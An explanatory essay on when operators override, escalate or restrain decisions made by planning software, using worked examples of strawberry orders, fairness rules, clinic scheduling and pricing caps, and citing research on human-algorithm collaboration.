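# Human Override and Escalation of Automated Decisions in Operational Planning Systems

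## How planning systems work and where a person can step in

Retailers, manufacturers, transport firms and public bodies use planning systems for much of their routine work. A planning system is software that turns forecasts, costs and limits into operating decisions, such as how much stock to order, what price to charge, who works on Saturday and which van goes where. Organisations usually leave a person, the operator, with power over these decisions. The operator may be a demand planner at head office, a store manager or a dispatcher at a depot. An operator can replace a decision with a different one (override) or pass the decision to a colleague with more knowledge or authority (escalation). Managers can also limit in advance what the system may decide (restraint).

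An error in one order costs one shop a little money, but if the error is in the software, it repeats in every shop that uses the software until someone notices. However, a manager who changes orders on a hunch can do worse than the software would have done alone. The main difficulty is telling when the software is wrong and when the manager is, and it helps to begin with what the software computes.

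### One order, from sales data to delivery

A hypothetical supermarket orders strawberries on Thursday evening to sell on Saturday. It pays £1 a punnet, charges £3, and throws away whatever is unsold at closing time.

The system starts with records of sales, prices and weather on past Saturdays. A person may need to correct these records. If the shelf was empty from three o'clock last Saturday, the shop sold less than customers wanted, and a forecast based on recorded sales will be too low. A manager who saw the empty shelf can mark the day as a stockout.

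The software computes a forecast from the records, for example 120 punnets with a standard deviation of 30 (roughly the size of a typical error). The manager can raise or lower the forecast before the system uses it.

The system then chooses the best order given the forecast, a step called optimisation. The best order is higher than 120 because each punnet short loses £2 of profit, while each punnet left over loses only the £1 that the shop paid for it. An extra punnet is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, times £2, exceeds the chance of binning it, times £1. These two amounts are equal when the order has a two-in-three chance of covering the day's demand. On a bell curve, that point lies 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 120 + 0.43 × 30, or about 133 punnets. The supplier ships trays of 12, so the system chooses 11 trays.

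Profit is the objective function here, the quantity the system maximises. The tray size is a constraint, a condition every plan must satisfy even if it reduces profit. Head office can change the costs and many of the constraints. Suppose it counts each wasted punnet as a loss of £2, because of disposal fees or a promise to cut food waste. The balance then moves to one in two and the order drops to 120 punnets, or 10 trays, though the forecast hasn't changed. The store manager in this example cannot change these settings, which affect the order in every store at once.

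The 11 trays now go into an order, which the manager can edit until a cut-off time. After the cut-off, the depot picks the trays, another program assigns them to a lorry and plans the route, and a driver delivers them. A dispatcher can still move trays from one store to another or reroute the lorry, usually at some cost. By Saturday afternoon the manager can do little except cut the price.

These stages match a general scheme from research on automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and they treat the degree of automation as a separate choice for each. A store can therefore have a fully automatic forecast and an order that somebody types in by hand, so calling its planning "automated" without naming the stage conveys very little.

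### What the operator's silence means, and four ways to change the plan

The system can present the figure of 11 trays to the manager as a recommendation, which takes effect only if she accepts it, or as a default decision, which takes effect unless she changes it. The screen may look the same in both cases. But if she goes home early on Thursday without responding, the shop will have no strawberries on Saturday under a recommendation and 132 punnets under a default decision.

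Suppose the school next door is holding a fair on Saturday. The manager has seen the posters, but the sales records contain nothing about the fair. She thinks demand will be closer to 150.

She can raise the forecast from 120 to 150 and let the system recompute the order, which is called an input adjustment. The same calculation then gives about 163 punnets, which rounds to 14 trays. Or she can leave the forecast alone and change the order itself from 11 trays to 14, which is called an override. Both methods give an order of 14 trays here, but they have different side effects. After an input adjustment, the system still applies its costs and constraints, so if the lorry has room for only 12 trays, the order stops at 12. Other plans that use the same forecast, such as the number of staff on the tills, also change. An override changes only the order, which may then exceed what the lorry can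 carry.

An override also leaves a record of two numbers, 11 and 14, which an analyst can later compare with what the shop sold. When the manager adjusts an input instead, the analyst can't separate that change from the rest of the forecast unless the software keeps the original figure. Analysts need this record to tell whether operators' changes help.

Escalation passes a decision to someone better placed to make it. Suppose the depot holds 300 trays and the stores have asked for 340 in total. The manager sees only her own store and cannot judge whether her fair matters more than another town's market day, so she passes her request to a regional planner who can see all the orders. The software could also do this automatically by sending every order that exceeds the depot's supply to the planner's queue.

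Restraint applies to a whole class of decisions, before anyone looks at a particular one. If the grower reports a contamination scare on Thursday morning, head office can pause all automatic orders for its strawberries. The pause stops harmless orders along with bad ones, and nobody has to examine any of them. A price cap is a milder restraint, as is a rule that every order above a certain size needs approval. The approval rule combines restraint with escalation, because the company sets one limit for the whole class and each order above it is escalated to a person.

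### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements come from control engineering, where a loop is a repeated cycle of measuring and acting. A thermostat runs its loop without a person. In the 1970s, engineers were building machines that could run some loops on their own but still needed a person nearby. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed one such group, remotely operated undersea vehicles. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term supervisory control for the person's role. Operators program a computer from time to time and keep receiving information from it, while the computer runs the loop.

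The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain that a supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing. In more elaborate systems, they find that the supervisor follows a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result in order to plan better. The strawberry order fits this cycle fairly well. Head office plans and instructs when it sets the cost of waste, the store manager monitors and intervenes, and somebody may learn on Monday from what was thrown away. In a company,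 unlike a lift, different people perform these steps, and the person who intervenes may never hear what the person who plans has learned.

Sheridan and Hennessy also distinguish between a strict and a looser sense of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information by itself, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In the looser sense, it processes data for display or works out the details of a person's command. They warn that a supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything she sees and does passes through the computer. The manager with 11 trays on her screen has this problem if nobody has told her whether the figure is a recommendation or a default decision.

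A "human in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. The second arrangement is familiar from military planning. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) anticipated aircraft that could make combat decisions. According to Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009), people would monitor execution and keep the authority to override.

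Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) traces "human in the loop" back to supervisory control and includes people who only supervise and handle exceptions. *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop*, a 2026 article in Supply Chain Management Review by the operations researchers Saravanan Venkatachalam and Arunachalam Narayanan, uses "on the loop" for a design in which people still approve the actions. In the case it describes, monitoring software at a consumer-goods manufacturer detects that orders in the eastern region are running more than 5% above plan. Other programs then revise the forecast, project a stockout within 14 days, compare remedies and recommend moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse. A planner receives an alert only after these steps, and approves the transfer. The planner no longer has to look for problems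 by running the models every week or month and reading the output. The safest way to test either label is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Here the transfer does not go ahead without the planner's approval, so by the ordinary definition the planner is in the loop.

On-the-loop supervision lets one person cover far more decisions, but engineers noticed a drawback early. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A planner who watches 5,000 default decisions a day cannot read them all, so whether she steps in at the right moment depends largely on what the software flags.

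### How much planning runs without people

Large companies have spent heavily on this software. The research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 243 senior leaders between 11 November and 18 December 2025, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to the trade outlet MHL News, 83% of the organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning, including AI. About 51% had spent between $3 million and $10 million, so roughly a third had spent more.

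Those figures are about money. For decisions, *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that by 2030 only 5% of the organisations that automate some of their planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. Gartner sells guidance on preparing for automation, so it has a commercial interest in the message that spending alone does not make a company ready. The forecast also depends on what counts as one decision. If every line on every store's order counts, a grocer whose system orders by default is already far past 10%. The figure is easier to believe if it refers to kinds of decision, or to the large ones. According to MHL News, Gartner sees more room for automation in replenishment and the ranking of orders, and expects the design of the warehouse network and the policy on how much stock to hold to continue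 to need human judgement.

Gartner's other forecasts are hard to reconcile with this one. *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Without Humans*, in MHL News, reports that Gartner predicts that share for 2031, one year after the date in the more cautious forecast. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns disruptions such as late ships and the other concerns planning decisions. For now, Gartner recommends that companies restrict full automation to low-risk decisions. Gartner (2025) expects 70% of large organisations to adopt AI-based forecasting by 2030 and promotes "touchless" forecasts, which need no regular adjustment by people. Most current products do not meet the demanding standard for full autonomy in Gartner (2026), which requires a system to generate the plans, pick the best one and execute it with no human intervention.

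Independent figures are scarce. The most useful comes from university researchers Kai Hoberg, Christina Imdahl and William Schmidt, who studied more than 475,000 order-related decisions from four years at one large maker of commercial vehicles. They trained a model to predict when a person's correction would improve on the algorithm. According to idw's *Human in the Loop 4.0* (2026), a university press release, they could automate around 84% of the decisions and leave the rest to people. This figure does not measure adoption, and one manufacturer's results may not apply across the industry. But it suggests that, for routine ordering, the low numbers in Gartner's forecast are due more to caution, poor data and organisation than to a constant need for a planner's judgement.

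Accounts from practice are similar, though many come from software vendors. David Vallejo of the software vendor SAP told TechTarget that customers want a person involved when a decision affects several companies or a promise to a customer, that this person mostly approves, and that many lower-impact decisions can run "lights out", with nobody involved. Josh Medow, who uses such tools and runs Mercury, a shipper of temperature-controlled medical goods, was more reserved. He does not plan to let AI act alone where a problem involves many parties. A delayed flight from Boston to London, for example, can mean finding another carrier, weighing the customer's options, updating the customs broker and telling the recipient.

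So a large company today may well have default decisions for strawberries, recommendations for moving stock between warehouses, and meetings for anything bigger. Rahwan gives two reasons for keeping a person near an automated system: the person can catch and correct its errors, and somebody remains to answer for the harm it does. Both are reasons to give the store manager an edit button, but neither establishes when she should use it. Rahwan adds that a human controller suits goals that everyone shares, such as landing a plane safely. A shared goal is easy to assume when the only issue is how many punnets one shop will sell, but harder to assume when the depot is 40 trays short and some town has to go without. Who should change a computed plan, and on what grounds?

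## Profit, fairness and harm in what a plan optimises

A regional planner with 300 trays and requests for 340 could let the software share them out. If the software maximises profit, it will fill the orders of the stores where a tray earns most and leave the other stores with the whole shortage. The software is working correctly, but a plan is optimal only with respect to its objective function, which can omit a cost or measure the wrong thing.

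Rostering software can leave harm to workers out of its calculations. Retailers use it to match staff to the number of customers expected each hour, so shifts change from week to week. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) traces most of these algorithms to methods for scheduling factory machines. It cites a 2016 survey in which 80% of American hourly workers reported hours that varied from week to week, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. Unpredictable shifts can harm workers' sleep and mental health and disrupt their child care, according to Christie (2022), in *Study finds worker-friendly scheduling boosts bottom line*. But if the objective function contains only wages and sales, giving workers less notice of a shift does not change its calculated cost.

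A proxy is a figure that stands in for something harder to measure. Suppose a council delivers meals to elderly people and has no direct measure of need, so its software plans the rounds using past requests as a proxy. Few people in one neighbourhood have heard of the service, so few ask for meals. The software sends few vans there, and next year's data will again show little demand.

### Who waits at the clinic

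An objective function can account for the right burden, such as waiting time, and still do harm, because a total doesn't show who bears it. Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so many book two patients into one slot. If two patients booked for nine o'clock each have a 90% chance of turning up, both will come on 81% of mornings and one will have to wait. If each has a 60% chance, both will come on only 36% of mornings. Software that minimises waiting will therefore double-book the patients it expects to miss appointments. But if one of these patients does come, there is a 60% chance that the other will too, a risk that patients with their own slots don't face.

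*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studies a large specialty clinic where black patients had a higher predicted chance of missing appointments. Such scheduling usually minimises a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the provider's overtime and idle time. With the clinic's data, state-of-the-art scheduling methods made black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

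They changed the software's objective from minimising everyone's waiting time to minimising the waiting time of whichever racial group expected to wait longest. The gap disappeared, and the schedule cost about the same as before. The methods they tried that did not use race explicitly failed to achieve both low cost and equal waiting. So deleting race from the data is not enough, at least in this clinic, and the method that works requires the clinic to record and use race.

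### Waste that moves upstream

A plan can also harm people who have no dealings with the company. Fashion brands reduce unsold clothing through "quick response", restocking the styles that sell instead of guessing the whole season's demand in advance. Some also upcycle leftover fabric into new clothes. Both practices look good in a report on unsold stock, but *Waste Not Want Not?* (Long and Gui, 2024) finds that quick response on its own can lead a firm to buy more fabric, in some cases enough to increase total waste and the industry's overall environmental harm. Adding upcycling can reduce total waste but further increases demand for fabric.

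The strawberry order illustrates the effect of upcycling. The shop lost £1 on each leftover punnet and ordered about 133. Suppose a jam maker offers 50p for each leftover, which halves the loss. The shop should then order about 145 punnets, enough to cover demand four times in five instead of two times in three. The shop throws away less, but the grower has to use more water and fertiliser to produce the 12 extra punnets. If the objective function counts only the shop's own waste, the jam deal looks like a clear improvement.

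Long told the Wisconsin School of Business in *Xiaoyang Long Examines Waste Reduction in Fashion's Upstream Supply Chain* (2025) that the increase upstream "sometimes" outweighs the saving downstream, and that firms need to account for the whole chain.

Charging a company for the harm it causes can also backfire if the charge covers only part of that harm. *Sustainability in the Fast Fashion Industry* (Long and Nasiry, 2022) models a firm that chooses how many styles to offer and how well to make them. Taxes on production and rules on waste disposal reduce the firm's leftover stock, but they may also lead it to lower quality. Customers then throw the clothes away sooner, as *Fast Fashion Business Model May Speed Up Environmental Decline* (Becker, 2022) explains. These findings come from mathematical models of a profit-maximising firm, so they show that the effect is possible, but not how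 common it is.

### Ways to share a shortage

When a plan affects several groups, someone has to decide how to compare their gains and losses. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, call the notion of the right objective "fairly nebulous" and concentrate on efficiency and fairness. Let uᵢ be the benefit that group i receives, in whatever unit the planner has chosen, and let there be n groups. Three common rules are:

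- Total benefit: maximise u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- Worst-off first, or max-min: maximise the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ.
- Proportional fairness: maximise log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ.

Because proportional fairness uses logarithms, it compares gains and losses as percentages. If one group has 80 units and another has 20, moving one unit to the poorer group raises its share by 5% and lowers the richer group's by 1.25%, so the move counts as an improvement. Transfers continue until no further shift would produce percentage gains larger than the percentage losses.

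A fairness rule usually reduces the total. The price of fairness expresses that reduction as a share of the best total:

price of fairness = (best total − total under the fair plan) ÷ best total

Suppose a company has 100 units to divide between two districts, A and B, which each need 80. A unit earns $10 in A and $6 in B. The table compares the most profitable plan with two fairer ones.

| Plan | Units to A | Units to B | Profit | Price of fairness |
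|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 80 | 20 | $920 | 0% |
| At least 40 units for B | 60 | 40 | $840 | 8.7% |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | $800 | 13.0% |

Each unit moved from A to B costs the company $4. Meeting B's floor of 40 units means moving 20, which costs $80. This also doubles B's supply, but the price of fairness does not count that benefit because it measures only the loss in the total being maximised. If going without a unit harms someone in B by over $4 more than it harms someone in A, the $920 plan was not the best one for the two districts together.

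If benefit means units received, max-min and proportional fairness both give the equal split here. They differ when one group needs more supply for the same benefit. Suppose half of what is sent to B spoils on a bad road. The total-benefit rule sends 80 units to A and 20 to B, so 90 usable units arrive. Max-min sends 67 to B so that each district gets about 33 usable units, or 67 in all. Proportional fairness sends 50 to each, so A gets 50 usable units and B gets 25, or 75 in all. Measured in usable units, the price of fairness is 26% for max-min and 17% for proportional fairness.

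A defender of max-min can reply that a bad road does not reduce what the people of B need. A critic can point out that 33 units rot on the way, and that A could have used most of them. Proportional fairness is a compromise, though its formula is no proof that percentages are the right thing to balance. The dispute over max-min hardly arises in the clinic, where the race-aware objective was a form of max-min, because waiting times could be made equal with almost no loss.

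The measure of benefit matters as much as the allocation rule. If the road is good and each district's benefit is measured by the profit earned there, max-min sends 37.5 units to A and 62.5 to B, so that each district earns $375. Residents of A would get fewer units because the company makes more profit per unit there, which few people would call fair.

### A weight or a constraint

A company that wants to protect B can add a weight to the objective function, for instance an extra $3 of notional profit for each unit that B receives. But a unit earns $4 more in A, so with any weight below $4 the system still sends 80 units there. With any weight above $4 it sends 20 units to A and 80 to B, which earns $680. No fixed weight per unit will make the system settle on 60 and 40.

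A penalty that grows with the shortage can do it. If the system subtracts 10 cents times the square of each district's shortfall, the best plan is 60 and 40. But if prices change and A's profit rises to $12 a unit, the best plan under the same penalty becomes 65 and 35. The main objection to weights is that a high enough profit can outweigh any harm. They also require someone to put a dollar value on a shortage, and few people can defend the value they choose.

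The alternative is to make the floor of 40 units for B a constraint. When A's profit rises to $12, B still gets its 40 units, and the company now gives up $120 for them. The objection is that constraints ignore cost, so the company would have to keep the floor even if each of those units cost it $1,000. A plan also gets no credit for giving B a 41st unit, and if only 30 units arrive, no plan can satisfy the constraint. The constraint still puts a price on fairness, because a company that sets the floor at 40 has agreed to give up $4 for the last unit, whether or not anyone worked that out.

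Many plans need both constraints and weights. A constraint suits a duty that extra profit should never override, such as a limit on drivers' hours or a price cap in an emergency. When a little more or less of a harm is tolerable, as with food waste, a weight is more suitable.

Another option is to rank the rules by importance, which *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes for AI systems in general and demonstrates with a short program. The program compares actions on the most important rules first and moves to the next level only when the actions break the same number of rules at the current one. It rejects an action that breaks a strict rule whenever an alternative breaks none. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the rules do not settle the choice. A person can then choose, or a secondary objective such as profit can break the tie.

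This avoids putting a price on each value, but the program counts only how many rules an action breaks, not how badly it breaks them. Suppose districts A and B must each get at least 40 units and only 60 arrive. Giving A all 60 breaks one rule, and so does giving A 20 and B 40, so the program treats the two plans as equal. If profit then breaks the tie in favour of the first plan, B gets nothing. Drechsler and Plump call their scheme intentionally simple and mention that a more sophisticated version could use quantities.

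They also point out that a constraint of any kind protects only what the model represents correctly. Suppose the company promises each district half of what it needs and estimates need from past sales. District B's shelves were often empty, so its records show a demand of 50 units when the true figure is 80. The guaranteed minimum is then 25 units instead of 40, but the software will report that the company has kept its promise.

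### Should ethics be in the model at all?

Operational researchers, whose field supplies much of the mathematics in planning systems, have argued for decades about where such concerns belong. Ormerod and Ulrich (2013), in *Operational research and ethics*, credit C. West Churchman, one of the field's founders, with the first systematic challenge in the United States to its value assumptions. He wanted researchers to examine their models' purposes and consequences as well as their efficiency.

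Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2002), in *Ethics outside, within, or beyond OR models?*, begin with the traditional view that ethics should stay outside the model. On this view, a model has scientific authority because it contains no value judgements, so other people can reproduce its results. The analyst still has duties, such as using accurate data and explaining what the model cannot do. They reply that companies apply these models to people, whose values affect what they do, and that leaving those values out is itself an ethical choice. An analyst who points to the model's objectivity may be avoiding responsibility for the result.

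People who want to include ethics in the model usually do so with weights. The operational researcher Jean-Pierre Brans proposed a separate set of ethical weights, chosen by independent experts, to represent the interests of society. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove ask who would choose the experts and how they would agree. They also warn that a manager who has already decided on a plan can pick weights that justify it, and that outsiders would struggle to detect this. In the example of the two districts, a manager who wants the $920 plan can announce a generous weight of $3.90 for every unit that reaches B, knowing that no weight below $4 will change the plan.

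They prefer what they call ethics beyond the model. The analyst keeps the model as objective as possible and states openly what it leaves out. People then discuss the options and rank them on ethical grounds, without putting numbers on the ranking. In their example, a company is choosing an energy source. The model ranks the options by cost, and a group of experts ranks them by respect for the environment. If the same option comes first on both lists, the choice is easy. If not, the decision-maker faces a dilemma that no formula resolves and has to take responsibility for the choice.

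Of the three, this one describes most accurately what a model can do, but it depends on people being willing to speak and having the time. *Ethics beyond the model* (Brocklesby, 2009) examines how social dynamics can get in the way of ethical practice. Lack of time is the more serious problem for automated planning. A board can spend months discussing an energy source, but nobody can discuss each of 5,000 orders a day. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (2022) attributes the renewed concern about ethics in operational research to the spread of autonomous devices that use the field's methods to make decisions.

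For routine decisions, then, people have to discuss the settings in advance. They can argue over whether B's minimum should be 30 or 40 units, publish the reasons, and add the result to the model as a constraint. Hosseini Dolatabad, in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, likewise assigns the choice of objectives and trade-offs to managers, because an algorithm optimises whatever objective it has. An operator who later thinks an order is unfair can then check whether the company considered the problem and accepted it, or never thought of it.

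### Does fairness have to cost profit?

Fairness has cost the company money in every example so far except the clinic. The clothing retailer Gap let researchers test whether this also holds for staff rosters. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which covered 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas between November 2015 and August 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 19 stores to a new way of scheduling and left 9 as controls.

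Managers in the 19 stores tried to keep shift start and end times the same from day to day, and to give each employee the same shifts every week. They offered a core group of part-timers a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Employees could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Stores that seemed short of staff at particular times received extra hours, which did not come out of their own budgets.

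Productivity rose by 5.1% relative to the control stores, because sales rose by 3.3% while labour hours fell by 1.8%. The comparison includes every store in its assigned group, however well its managers carried out the changes, so the gain is not inflated by leaving out stores that struggled. Kesavan and colleagues attribute the gain to greater employee effort and fewer obstacles to working rostered hours. In the earlier report on the same experiment, Williams and colleagues found that the treatment stores kept more of their experienced staff, although overall turnover did not change.

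That earlier report gives a larger rise in sales, 7%, but this is a median, so the journal article's 3.3% is the safer figure to quote. Neither figure measures profit. The report puts the extra revenue at $2.9 million over 35 weeks and the only out-of-pocket cost, extra staffing, at about $31,200, but it does not deduct the cost of the additional clothes sold. It also warns that a company-wide programme might require new scheduling software.

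The experiment has other limits. It involved one retailer, which helped to pay for the research, and only nine control stores. The researchers introduced the five changes together, so nobody can say which of them raised sales. The extra staffing may account for some of the gain, though total hours fell. Gap had already introduced two weeks' notice of schedules in all its American stores and abolished on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. The control stores had these reforms too, so the 5.1% excludes any effect they had.

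The price of fairness can never be negative, because a fairness rule only removes plans from consideration and so cannot improve on a plan that was already the best. Gap's old rosters were probably not the most profitable ones, which would explain the result. Unstable shifts lost the company effort and experience that its planning did not count. They were also unnecessary for following demand. Williams and colleagues found that changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which sent inaccurate shipment information, changed promotions at the last minute and arranged visits by executives.

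A company that corrects an error of this kind can treat its workers better and earn more. Dividing 100 units between districts A and B offers no such gain if the profit figures are right, because every unit for one district comes from the other. Gap's employees got steadier shifts, but most of those outside the core group of part-timers did not get more hours. At one retailer that Williams and colleagues cite, 45% of part-time sales staff wanted more hours from the company. The Gap experiment does not show that giving such workers more hours would pay for itself.

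## Override: when a person knows what the system does not

The usual reason for letting operators change a plan is that they sometimes know things that are missing from the system's data. The store manager who saw posters for the school fair is an example. Written out as premises, the argument for an override is:

1. The operator has private information.
2. The information bears on this decision, so the best decision with it differs from the best decision without it.
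3. The operator can turn the information into a better decision than the system's.

### Where the argument can fail

An operator may think information is private when the system already has it. Suppose the system has raised its estimate of strawberry sales from 120 to 140 punnets because the forecast is for a hot Saturday. If the manager sees the same forecast and adds another 20 punnets, the order counts the weather twice. This mistake is known as correlation neglect, because she treats two estimates as independent when they share a source. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who has private information and may combine it imperfectly with an AI system's recommendation. In their model, the advice is valuable only for what it adds to what the person already knows. Likewise, an operator's adjustment is valuable only for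 what it adds to the information the system already uses. According to a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own, and they gave the AI's information too little weight.

Other private information doesn't change the order. If a regular customer asks for three extra punnets, the ideal order rises from 133 to 136, which is still 11 trays. Private information may also be wrong, which is a reason to adjust the order less, but not to ignore the information. If the fair has an even chance of going ahead, the best order is between the 11 trays for a normal Saturday and the 14 for a fair. Rekik and colleagues (2017) simulated managers who receive a signal that may or may not be correct, and found that adjusting orders was beneficial.

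An operator with good information can still make a worse decision than the system. In laboratory studies, people tend to order too close to average demand. They may start from the average and not move far enough towards the most profitable order, which is one explanation Cachon and Schweitzer consider. If the manager correctly expects to sell 130 punnets on Saturday when the system forecasts 120, the best order is 143. If she orders 130, her order is slightly worse than the system's 133, even though her forecast is better.

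The argument also tacitly assumes that the operator wants what the company wants. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, analyses the choice between acting on an algorithm's prediction and delegating to someone who has private information but may have other aims. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe examples of both private information and other aims in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, drawing on a study by Sun and colleagues. The box-selection software did not account for goods that fold or compress, so workers could pack some orders in smaller boxes than it recommended. Workers also switched to larger boxes, perhaps to save themselves effort. A log that records only how often workers overrode the software would not separate these two kinds of override.

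### Naive advice weighting

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) describes a mistake well-informed people can make, called naive advice weighting. A person averages her own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not she knows something the algorithm doesn't.

An operator might always give her own forecast and the system's equal weight. On an ordinary day she has no special knowledge and her forecast is worse than the system's, but on another day she knows that a road closure will keep customers away.

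| | Ordinary day | Road closed |
|---|---|---|
| System's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Operator's forecast | 120 | 40 |
| Equal mix | 110 | 70 |
| Actual demand | 100 | 40 |
| Error of the mix | 10 | 30 |

She should have used the system's forecast on the ordinary day, when she had nothing to add, and her own on the day of the closure, when she knew something the system did not. By averaging the two, she gave the system's forecast the wrong weight on both days.

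No other fixed weight solves the problem. Suppose the road closes one day in 20. Equal weights give an average error of 11. If the operator always accepts the system's forecast, the average drops to 3, so a manager who looks only at averages will tell her to stop interfering. She would then ignore every road closure. To get rid of the remaining error, she has to distinguish days when the road is closed from days when it is open.

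In the first of three experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The second experiment tested telling people which inputs the algorithm uses, which the researchers call feature transparency. This reduced error by 25%, and it works even if the algorithm remains a black box. In the third, the researchers steered participants towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information, instead of averaging its predictions with their own. This reduced error by 34%.

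A company could copy both remedies cheaply. For example, the screen could list the forecast's inputs, such as past sales, price, weather and public holidays, beside the forecast. The manager could then see that the figure already allows for hot weather but not for a school fair or a closed road. She could start from the system's 100 and estimate how many customers the closure will keep away, instead of making her own forecast and averaging the two.

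The percentages come from an online task and measure prediction error, while field experiments on profit have found both gains and losses from human adjustments. A list of inputs may also do little for people who trust themselves too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people in a fact-checking task responded too weakly to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Automating the cases in which the AI was confident was beneficial, and showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing. This is a serious objection to routine overrides, but a dispatcher who has just heard about a road closure probably has more to add than a fact-checker.

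Experience doesn't always correct a habit of bad overrides, because the operator may never see the evidence against them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker learns whether the machine was right only if she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy. Even a rational person may never find out how accurate the machine is, and may go on overruling it. Similarly, a manager who cuts an order and sells out can't see how many more customers would have bought.

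### Knowing only that a number is too high

An operator may have good reason to think a decision is wrong without knowing the right one. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, ask when an operator should set a bound and let the algorithm decide within it. In their example, pricing software recommends that a filling station charge $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager caps her price at $5.00. The final price is the software's price or her cap, whichever is lower.

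Let x be the best price, which nobody knows, a the software's price and h the manager's cap. The company loses more the further the price is from x in either direction. There are three cases:

- If h is above a, the cap has no effect.
- If h is below a but not below x, the cap brings the price closer to the best one, so it helps.
- If h is below both a and x, the cap makes the price too low. It does harm unless the software's price was too high and would have cost even more.

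Write L(a) for the loss at the software's price and L(h) for the loss at the cap. The expected benefit of the cap is then

E[(L(a) − L(h)) × 1(h ≤ a)]

where E is the average over all the situations that might arise, and the last term equals 1 when the cap is at or below the software's price and 0 otherwise. If the best price is $4.90, the cap of $5.00 reduces the error from 20 cents to 10. If wholesale costs have jumped and the best price is $5.30, the same cap increases the error from 20 cents to 30.

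Chen and colleagues work out how accurate the manager has to be when the algorithm estimates an average from n past observations with standard deviation σ and the loss is the squared error. A cap that doesn't depend on the data is sure to help if its mean squared error, on the occasions when it is too low, is at most σ²/2n. For the strawberries, σ is 30 punnets. With records of 9 Saturdays, the limit is 50, so a cap that is too low should typically miss by no more than about 7 punnets. With 900 comparable days, that margin falls to 0.7 of a punnet. Some caps that fail this test still help, but every helpful cap must meet a weaker condition, which also gets stricter in proportion to n.

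Hardly any manager could meet that standard, so Chen and colleagues conclude that human bounds usually add nothing when an algorithm has plenty of data and improves with more. They make an exception for cases where more data does not bring the algorithm closer to the right answer.

A pricing system may not know what competitors charge. Suppose a station sells 120 − 20p + 10q units a day, where p is its own price and q is the price at the station around the corner. The software has no data on q. In the past, both stations always charged the same price, so the records show sales falling by only 10 units for each extra dollar. The software fits a line to these records and recommends $6, which is also the price the two stations would choose if they colluded. Now suppose the other station charges $4. At $6, the first station sells 40 units and takes in $240. If its manager matches the $4 price,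 it sells 80 units and takes in $320. More records from days when both stations charged the same price would not have changed the software's recommendation.

The software may also assume the wrong relationship between price and demand, such as a straight line when the true one is curved. A manager can limit the damage by keeping the price close to the one that earned the most in the past. The last exception is bad data. If a clerk enters one Saturday's sales as 1,200 punnets instead of 120, a ten-Saturday average that should be 120 comes out at 228. A manager who knows that the shop never sells more than 150 can catch the error without any news about the coming weekend. Overrides are therefore also justified when a manager has general knowledge of the business that the software lacks.

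### When the best plan is bad advice

Many plans consist of several steps, and an operator may follow one and reject the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study what this does to the plan as a whole. They assume that at each step the operator follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what she did before the software arrived:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

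Suppose a driver's usual route takes 60 minutes, and the software finds one that takes 50. The new route uses a bypass and then turns right at a junction where she habitually turns left. If she takes the bypass and then turns left, she hits heavy traffic and the journey takes 120 minutes.

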